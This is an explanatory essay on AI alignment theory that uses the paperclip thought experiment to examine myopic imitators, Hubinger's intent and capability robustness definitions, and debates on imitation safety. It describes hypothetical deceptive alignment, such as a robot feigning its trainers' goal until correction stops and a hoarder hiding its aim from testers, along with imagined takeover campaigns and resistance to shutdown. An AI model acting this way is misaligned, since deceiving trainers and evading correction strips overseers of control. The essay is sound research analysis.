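# Capability Robustness and Intent Alignment: Why a Myopic Agent That Misjudges People Can Still Be Unsafe

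## Background: myopic agents, intent alignment and capability robustness

A myopic agent is an artificial agent that gives no weight to anything beyond a narrow scope, usually its current step. AI safety researchers became interested in such agents because many of the failures they fear involve a system behaving well now to get something later. An agent that doesn't care about later has no reason to do this, but it can still do harm by being wrong about the people it serves or copies. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger (2021) illustrated this with an agent that watches someone buy paperclips and draws a disastrous conclusion. They called this a failure of capability robustness rather than intent alignment. Both terms came out of a few papers and blog posts from 2018 to 2020, and they are hard to understand without some older ideas from reinforcement learning.

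### Reward, discounting and myopia

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In the version that Sutton and Barto (2018) set out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. Steps often group into episodes, such as single games of chess, and each episode starts afresh however the last one ended. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, a weighted sum of the rewards still to come:

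$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows directly on the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Every further step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by $\gamma$. Economists describe impatient people in the same way: for Gabaix and Laibson, a discount factor of δ means that δ units of enjoyment now are worth as much as one unit in the next period. (Sutton and Barto call $\gamma$ the "discount rate", and Xu and Hubinger also write of a rate of zero. In economics a discount *rate* of zero usually means perfect patience, the exact opposite, so "discount factor" is the safer name.)

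Suppose a taxi driver can accept a £10 fare now, or spend this step driving empty to the station and pick up a £30 fare on the next. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the trip to the station is worth 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27, so the driver goes. The two options tie at $\gamma = 1/3$. With $\gamma = 0$, the trip is worth nothing, and the driver always takes the £10, however large the station fare. Sutton and Barto call an agent with $\gamma = 0$ "myopic" and note that taking the immediate reward can cut the agent off from larger ones. Xu and Hubinger call the same agent *time-limited myopic*, since an agent's scope could also be narrow in ways unrelated to time.

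The main reason to want a myopic agent is to avoid deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal afterwards. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and gives a toy example of a robot on a three-by-three grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but it has learned to want corner B. It will run five times. If it goes to B in either of the first two runs, the trainers correct its goal, but after those two runs they leave it alone. A robot that heads for B straight away is corrected and reaches B only once. A robot that goes to A twice and then to B reaches B three times. So a robot that cares about the total over all five runs, and understands its situation, will pretend to share its trainers' goal for the first two.

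A robot whose objective covers only the current run heads for B on its first run, where the trainers see it and correct it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore say that deceptive alignment requires, among other conditions, an objective that extends across parameter updates, which are the corrections training makes to the system's internal numbers. Otherwise, the system has no incentive to influence those updates.

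This hope can fail even if the agent is myopic. Xu and Hubinger imagine a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from every agent at steps later than the thousandth. An agent that does not know which step it is at, and puts more than a 10% probability on being past the thousandth, has reason not to press the button, even though it cares only about its present reward. Xu and Hubinger list several puzzles like this, in which an agent with short-sighted motives ends up acting as a far-sighted one would.

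### Training, thinking and imitation

Setting $\gamma$ to zero in a training program is easy, but the resulting system may not think myopically. Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training, which rewards each step only for itself, from myopic cognition, which is thinking aimed only at the present step. They think the training might produce the cognition but does not guarantee it, and they admit that it is unclear exactly what myopic cognition is.

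A waiter who gets his wages in cash each night works under something like myopic training, but he could still be charming tonight because he hopes to run the restaurant in two years. In Xu and Hubinger's terms, the cash is his *reward*, which the training environment provides, and running the restaurant is his *utility*, the thing he is internally trying to get.

A myopic agent may also have to consider the future because of how it is scored. Suppose a driving instructor marks each turn of the wheel immediately, based on where she expects the car to be in ten seconds. The pupil is marked only on the current turn, but has to look ahead to predict the mark. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted reward, so that an agent does not learn undesired multi-step plans that score well, even when its human overseers could not have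 spotted them. Because the reward depends on the long run, an agent trained this way may still consider consequences even though its training is myopic.

Xu and Hubinger's standard example of a myopic agent is an imitator, which tries to do what a person, called the demonstrator, would do in its place. An apprentice baker who asks what the master would do with the dough is an imitator, and a myopic apprentice asks only about the present step. A myopic imitator would never copy badly now to make copying easier later. For instance, it would not give someone a simple plan just because a person carrying out a simple plan is easy to imitate. The argument for safety is that a human in the agent's position would take only safe actions, so an agent that does what the human would do also takes only safe actions. Xu and Hubinger add an important caveat in a parenthesis, that any imperfect imitation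 would be unsafe.

### From motives to two kinds of robustness

In 2018, the word "alignment" had several meanings, some very broad. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers motives and explicitly excludes knowledge and ability. Christiano's model is a human assistant who is honestly doing their best but may still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching the assistant more would make them better at their job but, by Christiano's definition, no more aligned.

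In Christiano's definition, an assistant can be trying to do what the operator wants even if it is wrong about what that is. Suppose the assistant buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the assistant is aiming at *whatever the operator wants*. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "what the operator wants". On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to be aiming at the oranges themselves. Christiano thought the *de re* reading defensible but less useful, because it brings in many problems that he considered less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. He also called his definition extremely imprecise, since it is hard to say what "trying" means for a machine, and even harder to say what a person wants.

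Christiano had earlier treated this problem as part of the "AI control problem", following Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and had used "the alignment problem" for the task of building AI systems that share human values. He changed his terminology after some people raised concerns about the word "control". In a December 2021 interview with Filan, he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same property of trying to do what people want.

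The other half of the distinction came from thinking about systems that go wrong *off-distribution*, in situations that differ from those they saw in training. A person who learned to drive on dry roads and meets ice for the first time is off-distribution. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The trainers reward it for reaching a door, but "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the door, or it may go to a red object, quickly and without a wrong turn.

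Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, made the general point in a short note, *2-D Robustness* (2019). He proposed dividing robustness, or how well a system keeps working when conditions change, into two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", rather than treating it as a single quantity, as people usually do. In a new situation, an agent can break down and achieve little, or it can stay competent and achieve the wrong thing. He thought the second failure more dangerous in general, because a sufficiently capable agent might hinder attempts to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always good, and he suggested that we might prefer some systems to become totally confused in new situations rather than skillfully pursue a wrong objective.

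The maze example can illustrate all four combinations. Two of the cells below are cases from Hubinger and colleagues, and the right-hand column extends the same example.

| | Skill holds in the new maze | Skill fails in the new maze |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim stays good (reach the door)** | The agent walks to the blue door. | The agent looks for the door, loses its way and never arrives. |
| **Aim goes bad (reach something red)** | The agent walks straight to a red box and ignores the door. | The agent looks for red things, loses its way and never arrives. |

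An observer would have trouble telling the two agents in the right-hand column apart, since both wander about. Relatedly, Mikulik conceded that he had no obvious way to measure the two axes separately, whereas robustness on a single scale is easy to measure by comparing a system's performance on its training objective before and after conditions change.

### Hubinger's definitions

By late 2020 researchers were using "inner" and "outer" alignment in conflicting ways, and Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, tried to set out definitions that fit together. He needed a way to describe an agent's aim that would work for any system, even one with no explicit goal inside it. The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues had supplied this in the *behavioural objective*, the goal that the system's behaviour appears to serve. More formally, it is the objective that would be recovered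 by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does. People make such inferences informally. If a neighbour takes an umbrella only on cloudy mornings, you conclude that he wants to stay dry. Hubinger and colleagues observed that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, but it is not a useful one, since it is just to behave like a bottle cap.

Hubinger's main definitions follow, each illustrated with a gardener. The "optimal policy" for an objective is what an agent would do if it pursued that objective and never made a mistake.

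- An agent is *impact aligned* if it takes no action that we would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. A gardener meets this standard if he does nothing in your garden that you would call a disaster, for whatever reason.
- An agent is *intent aligned* if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned with humans. This gardener is after a garden you would be happy with. He may still prune the roses in the wrong month.
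- An objective is *outer aligned* if all models that perform optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned. Paying a gardener by the sack of weeds fails this test, because the best possible earner would plant weeds.
- An agent is *objective robust* if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned with the objective of its training. A gardener who learned his trade where every yellow flower was a weed, and came away with the goal of pulling up yellow flowers, is not. He will take your daffodils.
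- An agent is *capability robust* if it performs well on its behavioural objective even off-distribution. A gardener from a rainy country who waters cactuses every day until they rot wants them to live, and fails at it.

*Inner alignment* is the special case of objective robustness for systems that internally search for actions or plans that score well on an objective of their own. Such a system is inner aligned when the optimal policy for that internal objective is impact aligned with the training objective.

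Hubinger joined the definitions in a diagram whose arrows are implications. The two that matter most here are:

outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

For the upper line, suppose you pay the gardener by a scheme that tracks what you want from a garden, and the goal he learned from working under it still matches the scheme when he moves somewhere new. His goal is then a good one, which is intent alignment. He could still ruin a garden by pursuing that goal unskillfully, so the lower line adds the requirement that he pursue it effectively in unfamiliar places too. If he meets both conditions, he has a good goal and takes good actions.

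The arrows run only one way, because the conditions on the left are sufficient but not necessary for the result on the right. The man who wants to pull up every yellow flower does your daffodils no harm if he can't find the garden gate, so he is impact aligned for now, despite his bad aim and lack of skill. A gardener on a foolish pay scheme may still love gardens, and so be intent aligned without outer alignment. Harmless behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence that any particular condition holds.

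Hubinger's version of intent alignment also differs slightly from Christiano's. Christiano asked what the agent is trying to do, as the agent itself would describe it. Hubinger asked what would happen if something pursued, without error, the goal that an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. For the assistant with the apples, whether the two questions have the same answer depends on which goal the observer infers.

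Myopia belongs on the upper line of the diagram because it is a proposed remedy for deceptive alignment. Hubinger classes deceptive alignment as a failure of objective robustness, since a deceptive system is trying to do the wrong thing and may be doing it very well. Xu and Hubinger say that myopia does not contribute to capability robustness, which is on the lower line, and that "we only hope it helps create intent aligned agents". An agent could have no interest in the future and a goal that nobody would object to, and still lack the skill needed for the last step to impact alignment.

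## The paperclip thought experiment step by step

The agent in the paperclip example deceives nobody, so it succeeds by the standard that first drew researchers to myopia. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates that standard most clearly with the basic version of its button. An agent that presses the button gains 1 point in the current episode and loses 10 in the next, while an agent that doesn't press it gets 0 in both. Episodes normally start afresh, but here the penalty deliberately carries over to show whether the agent cares about what happens after its own episode ends.

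If an episode counts as one step, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ values a press at $1 - 10\gamma$ points, so it presses only if $\gamma$ is below 0.1. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ values the press at −8 and leaves the button alone, while one with $\gamma = 0.05$ values it at +0.5 and presses. A larger penalty lowers the threshold. For a loss of 1,000 points, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.001, and only an agent with $\gamma = 0$ presses no matter how large the later loss is.

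Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press the button, even though pressing looks foolish. They mention the marshmallow test, which measures whether a child can put off a treat to get a better one. They want agents that press because an agent that refrains gives up reward now for more reward later, and a deceptive agent makes the same trade. The robot on the grid that went to corner A first was in effect leaving the button alone.

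The post also lists ways this protection can fail. An agent that expects its predecessors to reason as it does may conclude that if it refrains from pressing the button, they refrained too, so it gets 0 points in the present episode instead of 1 − 10 = −9. The agent's goal for the present step could also simply be "do not press the button", in which case it won't press, however short-sighted it is.

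### Ngo and Shah on myopic training

The obvious way to get a myopic agent is to train it myopically. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that the drawbacks of doing so outweigh the benefits. Myopic training rewards each action on its own, so the supervisor has to predict the action's later effects and include them in the reward. If an agent sends an email, for example, the supervisor has to judge it immediately, whereas in ordinary training they could give it zero reward and then a high or low reward once the reply arrives.

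Ngo also doubted that the extra work buys anything. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval that a supervisor gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. Now give an ordinary, far-sighted agent this reward instead:

$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

For the far-sighted agent, an action's value is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best next action. If every action's value is its approval $M$, the second term equals the amount that the formula subtracts, leaving $M(s,a)$. The far-sighted agent therefore ranks its actions just as the myopic one does. Conversely, if we knew the ideal long-run reward, the best mark for an action would be its full long-run value, and the agent would have to look ahead like the driving instructor's pupil. Ngo also did not expect myopic training to stop an agent from manipulating its supervisor, since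 a supervisor who marks each action by where it seems to lead may approve every step of a plan to mislead him.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, accepted the equivalence and agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. He defended myopic training on different grounds, arguing that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe the best-scoring outcome, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles because that scored well. A person approving the boat's moves one at a time would not have approved of circling. Likewise, a supervisor who wants berries will disapprove if they see the agent trying to take over the world to get more.

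Ngo replied that if the supervisor approves of actions to the extent that he expects them to bring in berries, the agent will learn to do whatever brings in berries, including dangerous things. He thought it doesn't help that most ways of approving are safe if none of the safe ones encourages the behaviour we want. Ngo and Shah traced much of their disagreement to whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, at least when the supervisor is more intelligent than the agent. His argument seems right for steps that a supervisor would immediately recognise as bad, but it is weaker for steps whose purpose the supervisor cannot see.

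Both men were discussing errors in the feedback that people give. The paperclip agent makes a different kind of error. Its feedback may have been faultless, but it drew the wrong conclusion about people. A supervisor who had to approve each action would presumably stop it early on. But after training, an imitator acts on its own guess about what a person would do, and it lacks Shah's safeguard unless somebody adds it.

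### From a shopper to the universe

Xu and Hubinger give the example in a couple of sentences, so the reader has to fill in the steps. The full argument is roughly as follows.

1. The agent is a myopic imitator, so at each step it does what it thinks the demonstrator would do.
2. It has to work out what the demonstrator would do from what it has seen people do.
3. What it has seen fits several rules, which agree about the situations it has seen and disagree about others.
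4. It puts most of its confidence in a wrong rule.
5. It reaches a situation in which the wrong rule and the right one disagree, and it follows the wrong one.
6. Its actions there have enormous effects, which nobody stops or reverses in time.
7. So the agent does enormous harm, although it gave no weight to the future and was trying only to copy people.

The first five steps are ordinary and would describe most people in their first week in a colleague's old job. Nearly all the difficulty is in the sixth step, and some is in the fourth, because the wrong rule in the post is too weak to produce the result. An agent that believes people tend to acquire paperclips will buy some. To turn the universe into paperclips, it must also believe that people acquire as many as they can, by any method open to them. The post does not explain how the agent would infer this from one purchase.

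An example with invented figures illustrates the milder error. An imitator takes over the stationery shopping in an office and considers two possible rules for the person it copies, "buys when the box is empty" and "buys whenever possible". It starts with odds of 1 to 3, giving the first rule a probability of 25% and the second 75%.

The second rule might get such a head start just by being shorter. *How complex are myopic imitators?* (2022), a theoretical post on which sorts of imitator training would tend to find, uses a model in which each extra bit in a program's description roughly halves its prior probability. On that model, odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a difference of only about 1.6 bits, and 20 bits would mean odds of about a million to one. (The post is clear that its assumptions do not hold for current deep learning systems.)

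Every purchase the imitator has seen happened when the box was empty. Both rules predict a purchase then, so the observations favour neither, and the odds are still 1 to 3 after a thousand of them. When the box is full one morning, the imitator buys because it is 75% confident in the rule that predicts a purchase in that case too.

Now suppose that it had also watched the demonstrator on a single day when the box was full and no purchase followed. Say that such a day has probability 0.95 under the first rule and 0.05 under the second. The odds become

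$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} = \frac{19}{3}$$

in favour of the first rule, and confidence in "buys whenever possible" falls to 3/22, or about 14%. A second day of the same kind would take it below 1%. The thousand purchases were worthless for telling the two rules apart, and one uneventful morning was nearly enough.

This calculation does not use the discount factor $\gamma$. At step $t$, the imitator's action matches the demonstrator's with probability $m_t$. A far-sighted imitator maximises $m_t + \gamma m_{t+1} + \gamma^2 m_{t+2} + \cdots$, while a myopic one maximises only $m_t$. If today's choice has no effect on how easy the later steps are to match, the later terms are the same whether or not the imitator buys the paperclips. Both imitators therefore pick the action with the highest $m_t$, which is buying the paperclips.

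The condition rules out giving people simple plans to make them easier to copy, but it also rules out asking questions. Suppose the box is full every day, and the imitator can spend today asking which rule is right. Nothing else will ever correct the imitator. The demonstrator would not have asked, so today counts as a mismatch, but from tomorrow the imitator will match perfectly. If it never asks, it expects to match 75% of the time, for a total value of $0.75/(1-\gamma)$. If it asks, it gets nothing today and a full match on every later day, for a total of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. So it asks only if $\gamma$ is above 0.75, and a myopic imitator never asks. Myopia removes a reason to deceive people, but here it also removes a reason to check with them. A designer can add the checking by hand, as *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) does with an imitator that requests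 more data when it is unsure.

### How an agent with no foresight can carry out a plan

Converting the universe into paperclips would take a very long series of coordinated steps. An agent that cares only about the present step might still manage it by imitating a person who plans ahead.

*How complex are myopic imitators?* describes an agent as a set of generators, which propose candidate actions or thoughts, and evaluators, which choose among them. An imitator's model of a human must contain at least one evaluator that weighs distant consequences, because humans weigh them. The post therefore calls an agent myopic if all its "decision points" are myopic, where a decision point is an evaluator whose choice could become the agent's final output. The evaluator inside the modelled human is not a decision point, because it works out what the human would prefer, and the imitator then outputs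 the human's predicted action because it is the predicted action. According to the post, the definition needs a clean separation between the two kinds of information, which real systems may blur.

To predict a good chess player's next move, it helps to work out how the opponent will answer several moves later, even if the predictor doesn't care who wins. The pseudonymous researcher janus (2023) uses this example in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post that GPT-4 mostly wrote from a human's ideas, and separates three meanings of "myopia". An agent may not think about the future at all. It may think about the future but place no value on it. Or it may be "consequence-blind", meaning it chooses without regard to any effect its choice will have. The chess predictor thinks about the future, so it is not myopic in the first sense, but it can still be myopic in the other two.

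Suppose an imitator has come to believe that its demonstrator wants every steelworks in the country to make paperclips. One day it asks what such a person would do, and it calls the bank. The next day it asks again and makes an offer for a wire factory. It takes each step only because the imagined person would take it, but after a year the steps add up to a campaign. In a reply to Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point about an AI that designs a complicated machine using myopic parts. The transistors in a computer contain no models of the future either, but the whole system can still be far-sighted.

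The agent's safety therefore depends largely on whom it copies, or thinks it copies. According to janus, a consequence-blind system that predicts power-seeking agents will still output power-seeking actions, although the power would go to the agent it is simulating. Likewise, an agent that faithfully copies a deceiver would deceive. janus thinks that training a language model on human text is consequence-blind in theory, because the text exists before the model predicts any of it, but that this is no longer fully true once the training text comes from other models.

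A myopic imitator can also copy the wrong thing altogether. One of the two leading myopic designs in *How complex are myopic imitators?* is a "training set predictor", which predicts the contents of its training data rather than what a person would do. According to the post, it is likely to generalise terribly in some cases. In the stationery example, a predictor trained on a record made up entirely of purchases would predict another purchase, whatever the state of the box.

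### Could a poor judge of people convert the universe?

The story requires an agent that cannot tell why someone buys paperclips but can reorganise all available matter. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), give reasons to doubt that an AI trained to imitate humans could be like this. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let people die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it probably won't do this.

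Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite view. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) makes the one closest to the paperclip case, that an imitator good enough to copy human decisions should also learn something like the planning process behind them. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, the danger is that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator may therefore mistake some human behaviour for perfect pursuit of X, and then pursue X perfectly itself in similar situations. For most X, that would mean first taking control of everything. If X is making paperclips, this argument supplies the step from the shop to the universe that Xu and Hubinger left out.

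Cohen and Hutter question why an AI clever enough to take over the world would be unable to tell human plans from perfect ones. They add that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and a theory that people act like people nearly everywhere but become flawless optimisers in a few contexts would be strangely complicated. Nobody has ever pursued a goal "perfectly" in the sense that involves taking over the world. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is being very thorough, but is still easy to tell from someone who first takes over the world to make sure the wording is right.

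This is a strong reply to the literal paperclip story. In the example above, two uneventful mornings were enough to rule out "buys whenever possible", and a large record of human life contains an immense number of similar occasions, such as every time someone walked past a stationery shop. "Acquires as many as possible by any means" fits the record even worse, since no one in it behaved that way.

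It is also unclear where the imitator would get the skill. It can predict that a paperclip fanatic would ring the bank, because people know how to do that, but nobody knows how to convert the universe into paperclips. Cohen and Hutter make the corresponding point about an imitator writing a story in which an artificial superintelligence takes over the world. The story can only contain a scheme that a human author would think up, and such a scheme would not work outside the story. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues more generally that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it learned from, although it presents this as a limit on how useful imitation would be.

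Others expect systems trained by imitation to surpass human abilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train systems on almost all the available text, along with images and video, rather than on one person. Such a system can also write and run its own tools, and search through far more possibilities than a person can, as the Go program AlphaGo did. Human groups pool their abilities too, but only as fast as they can talk and write. The paper adds that an AI may copy itself, which could be enough to take a system trained by imitation past human abilities. These considerations make it doubtful that human skill is a firm limit, but they lend little support to the story's other assumption, that the AI misjudges what people want. A system that has learned from most of what people ever wrote should also be good at guessing why they buy paperclips.

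The thought experiment is more believable if the agent did not get its skill from imitating people. Xu and Hubinger say that the agent *intends* to imitate people, but not that it learned everything it can do that way. It might have learned engineering from simulations and physics problems, then been told to do what a person would do, with very few observations of people to go on. Even then, it would have to be badly overconfident, because a good engineer would know that so few observations prove little. Nothing rules out such an agent, but no one has shown that training is likely to produce one.

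Cohen and Hutter's case also has gaps. They defend *advanced* imitators, which by assumption copy people well, while the paperclip agent by assumption copies them badly. Both arguments could be sound, and the disagreement would then be about whether an imitator ever goes through a stage in which it has great power but still misreads people. Cohen and Hutter think this is improbable, and their reasons are good for an agent whose power and whose knowledge of people come from the same data.

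Another worry is about the argument's first step, that no human has taken total control of humanity. No human has had the chance, so we have no direct evidence of what a person would do with it. Some people might well use it to rule over everyone else. This doesn't affect the second point, that very few would choose extinction, but the conclusion covers only extinction, and there are many bad outcomes short of that.

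Cohen and Hutter also think that an imitator would have little tendency to deceive. Unlike the robot on the grid, they argue, a goal-seeking part inside an imitator need not model a world that continues beyond the next update to its parameters, because it exists only to the extent that it helps with the current prediction. During training, it would only have to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. They remark that a rock could do that, so further training should replace the scheming part with something simpler. If they are right, imitators tend to be myopic in the relevant way without anyone designing them to be, and misjudging people accounts for more of the remaining danger.

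Their reassurance applies to pure imitators, which the most advanced language models are not. Developers usually take a system that predicts human text and train it further to earn reward while staying close to the original predictor. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found this arrangement unreliable.

### Is every imperfect imitation unsafe?

An imperfect imitation can do little harm. The imitator in the office bought one unnecessary box of paperclips, which someone can return to the shop. Xu and Hubinger's passing remark that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe is therefore wrong if taken literally. It makes more sense as a comment on their argument for safety, which relies on the agent doing what a human would do. If the agent sometimes does something else, it may still do no harm, but the argument no longer gives any reason to expect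 that.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, uses a milder standard, under which an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour "sufficiently well" should be aligned too. It is hard to say what counts as sufficient. A low error rate is not enough by itself. An imitator that goes wrong once in 10,000 steps on average has about a 63% chance of making at least one error in its first 10,000, and whether this matters depends on what the error does. The error rate is also hard to measure in advance. A test of the office imitator on a thousand days with an empty box would have found no errors, even though it would have been wrong every day the box was full.

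The harm from an error depends on how far its effects reach and whether anyone can reverse them. If a single imitator did the shopping for 100,000 offices, the same mistake could cost a few hundred thousand pounds in one morning, but the offices could return the goods. A robot that works beside people affects far fewer of them, but nobody can undo an injury. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) warns that in such settings even small or rare mistakes can hurt someone, and that developers do not understand precisely enough how systems trained purely by imitation behave outside their training data. The universe full of paperclips is a catastrophe more because the error affects everything and nobody can reverse it than because the original misunderstanding was large.

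Errors can also build on one another. Cohen and Hutter observed in their 2021 paper that one mistake by an imitator can lead to completely different events unless the environment restarts. If someone emptied the office's paperclip box every night, the imitator's purchases would do no harm. Since nobody does, the first unnecessary purchase leaves the office with two full boxes, a situation the demonstrator never got into. The imitator has never seen what a person does there, so it falls back on its rule and buys a third.

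## Whether the paperclip error is a failure of capability or of intent

Anyone who found three full boxes of paperclips in the office's stationery cupboard would know that something had gone wrong, but not what, because at least three different agents could have put them there.

The developers of the first agent rewarded it for every paperclip it acquired, and acquiring paperclips became its goal. Hubinger calls this an outer alignment failure, because even a perfect learner with unlimited data would end up with a bad goal.

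The developers of the second agent rewarded it for keeping an office supplied. In every training office, paperclips were the only thing that ran out, so "keep the office supplied" and "get more paperclips" always earned the same reward. The agent learned the paperclip goal. This is a failure of objective robustness, like that of the agent that learned to look for red things in mazes where every door was red.

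The third agent, from *Open Problems with Myopia*, wants to do what the office manager would do but wrongly believes that she buys paperclips whenever she can. Xu and Hubinger describe it as "not robustly capable", so in Hubinger's scheme its error is a failure of capability robustness.

The last two agents are hard to tell apart because the developers rewarded something sensible in both cases. One way to separate them is to show each agent good evidence that people don't hoard paperclips, such as months of records showing that the manager bought none when the cupboard was full.

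| | What it wants | What it gets wrong about people | What it does after seeing the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewarded for paperclips** | Paperclips | Nothing | Keeps buying |
| **Picked up the goal in training** | Paperclips | Nothing | Keeps buying |
| **Misjudges the manager** | To do what she would do | It thinks she hoards | Stops |

If an agent wants paperclips, learning a fact about people from the records has no bearing on its goal. But if an agent was trying to imitate people and bought paperclips only because it had misjudged them, the same fact removes its reason to buy.

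This correction test can go wrong in two ways. First, a mistaken imitator may fail to learn from the records and keep buying, and so look like a hoarder. Strong initial confidence in the wrong rule is unlikely to cause this by itself. In the earlier example, each uneventful day with a full box multiplied the odds against "buys whenever possible" by 19. An imitator that started with odds of a million to one in favour of that rule would think it probably false after five such days. But an agent that stopped learning after training might never use the records.

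The opposite error is worse. A far-sighted hoarder that understands the test may stop buying until the tester leaves, as the robot on the grid went to corner A until its trainers left it alone. A myopic hoarder would hide its goal only if the tester could intervene within the same step, because stopping would get it fewer paperclips now and it doesn't care about later ones. So myopia should make the paperclip error easier to diagnose, even though it doesn't prevent the error.

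### Trying to do what people want

By Christiano's definition, which asks only what an agent is trying to do, the mistaken imitator looks as aligned as the assistant who bought apples for someone who preferred oranges. (This assumes that the operator wants to be imitated. An operator who wanted something else from the agent would have a different complaint.)

The verdict relies on Christiano's *de dicto* reading, in which the imitator is trying to do "whatever people do". In the *de re* reading, it is trying to hoard paperclips, which people don't do.

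The correction test picks out agents that are aligned in the *de dicto* sense. Suppose you want to send flowers to the winner of a race, and you think Ann won when Bea did. If someone tells you that Bea won, you change the address. If you still send the flowers to Ann, you probably never aimed to send them to the winner.

Christiano's assistant also has a reason to ask questions that the imitator lacks. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, he expects an aligned AI to decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to the operator, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. The myopic imitator never asked about paperclips, because the manager would not have asked and the benefit would have come only later. A myopic agent that aims at what the manager *wants* might still ask, because she may want it to check with her at this step,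 before it fills the cupboard. The myopic imitator therefore stays silent partly because it is an imitator, and a designer could change that without making it care about the future.

Such an agent can still misjudge when to ask, which Christiano counts as another mistake an aligned AI could make. But he thinks that if an assistant cannot even recognise its operator or communicate with them, it may make no sense to ask whether it is aligned. An agent that believes people want the universe turned into paperclips may understand people almost that poorly, even if it is skilled in other areas such as metallurgy.

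Wei Dai pressed Christiano to say when an AI that misjudges its user no longer counts as trying to do what the user wants. He imagined an AI that works out its user's wishes by a fixed procedure, which usually works but misses the user's objection to "mindcrime", which means running simulations so detailed that the simulated people can suffer. Wei Dai thought some errors must be so large, or of such a kind, that nobody would still describe the AI that way, but he could not say which ones.

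Christiano replied that missing the problem with mindcrime is a moral error and compatible with alignment. He contrasted this with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone, which hides its plot because it knows that its operators do not want to die. He added that an AI could in principle kill everyone, even secretly, because of an honest mistake, and he thought any sensible definition would have to allow for this. For Christiano, then, whether an agent was aligned depends much more on what it knew than on the size of the disaster.

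This reply works well for a single sudden mistake, but less well for the paperclip story, which takes a long time. People would have been shouting at the agent to stop long before it reached the steelworks. An imitator that took their shouting as evidence about what people want would start to doubt its rule. If it carried on anyway, "trying to do what people would do" would describe it poorly. The agent in the full story must either act very fast or be very bad at learning from people's objections, and in the second case Wei Dai's doubt seems justified.

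Wei Dai also suggested a more formal definition that measures an AI's alignment by how much of the universe's achievable value it would secure with unlimited computing power. Christiano objected that this doesn't capture how the AI behaves in the real world, where its imperfect picture of people matters a great deal. He was willing to call an AI "asymptotically aligned" if it would make the best decisions by its operator's standards given both unlimited computing power and perfect information about the operator. The correction test is an approximation to this that is easier to run, in which the agent gets a little more information about people and we check whether its behaviour improves.

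Other people in the discussion used "alignment" more broadly. One thought that if developers cannot foresee every way a system might fail, an aligned system should at least fail gracefully. The paperclip agent does not, so it is misaligned under this standard even though its motives are the same. Wei Dai worried that when Christiano called a system "aligned", readers used to a broader meaning would assume he was promising more than he was. For example, a developer who described the paperclip agent as aligned would be correct in Christiano's terms but would badly mislead most customers.

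### The goal an observer would infer

Under Hubinger's definitions, the paperclip agent probably has a bad aim and plenty of skill, the reverse of the diagnosis that he and Xu gave in *Open Problems with Myopia*. He identifies an agent's aim with its behavioural objective, and an observer who watches this agent fill one cupboard after another will probably infer "acquire paperclips". Perfect pursuit of that goal would be catastrophic, so the agent is not intent aligned. It is capability robust, because it pursues the goal with great success in situations unlike its training.

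One could reply that the observer hasn't seen enough. Hubinger's formal definition uses perfect inverse reinforcement learning, and he suggests imagining it with unlimited data. An observer with unlimited data would also see the agent stop buying after it read the manager's records, which the goal "acquire paperclips" does not explain.

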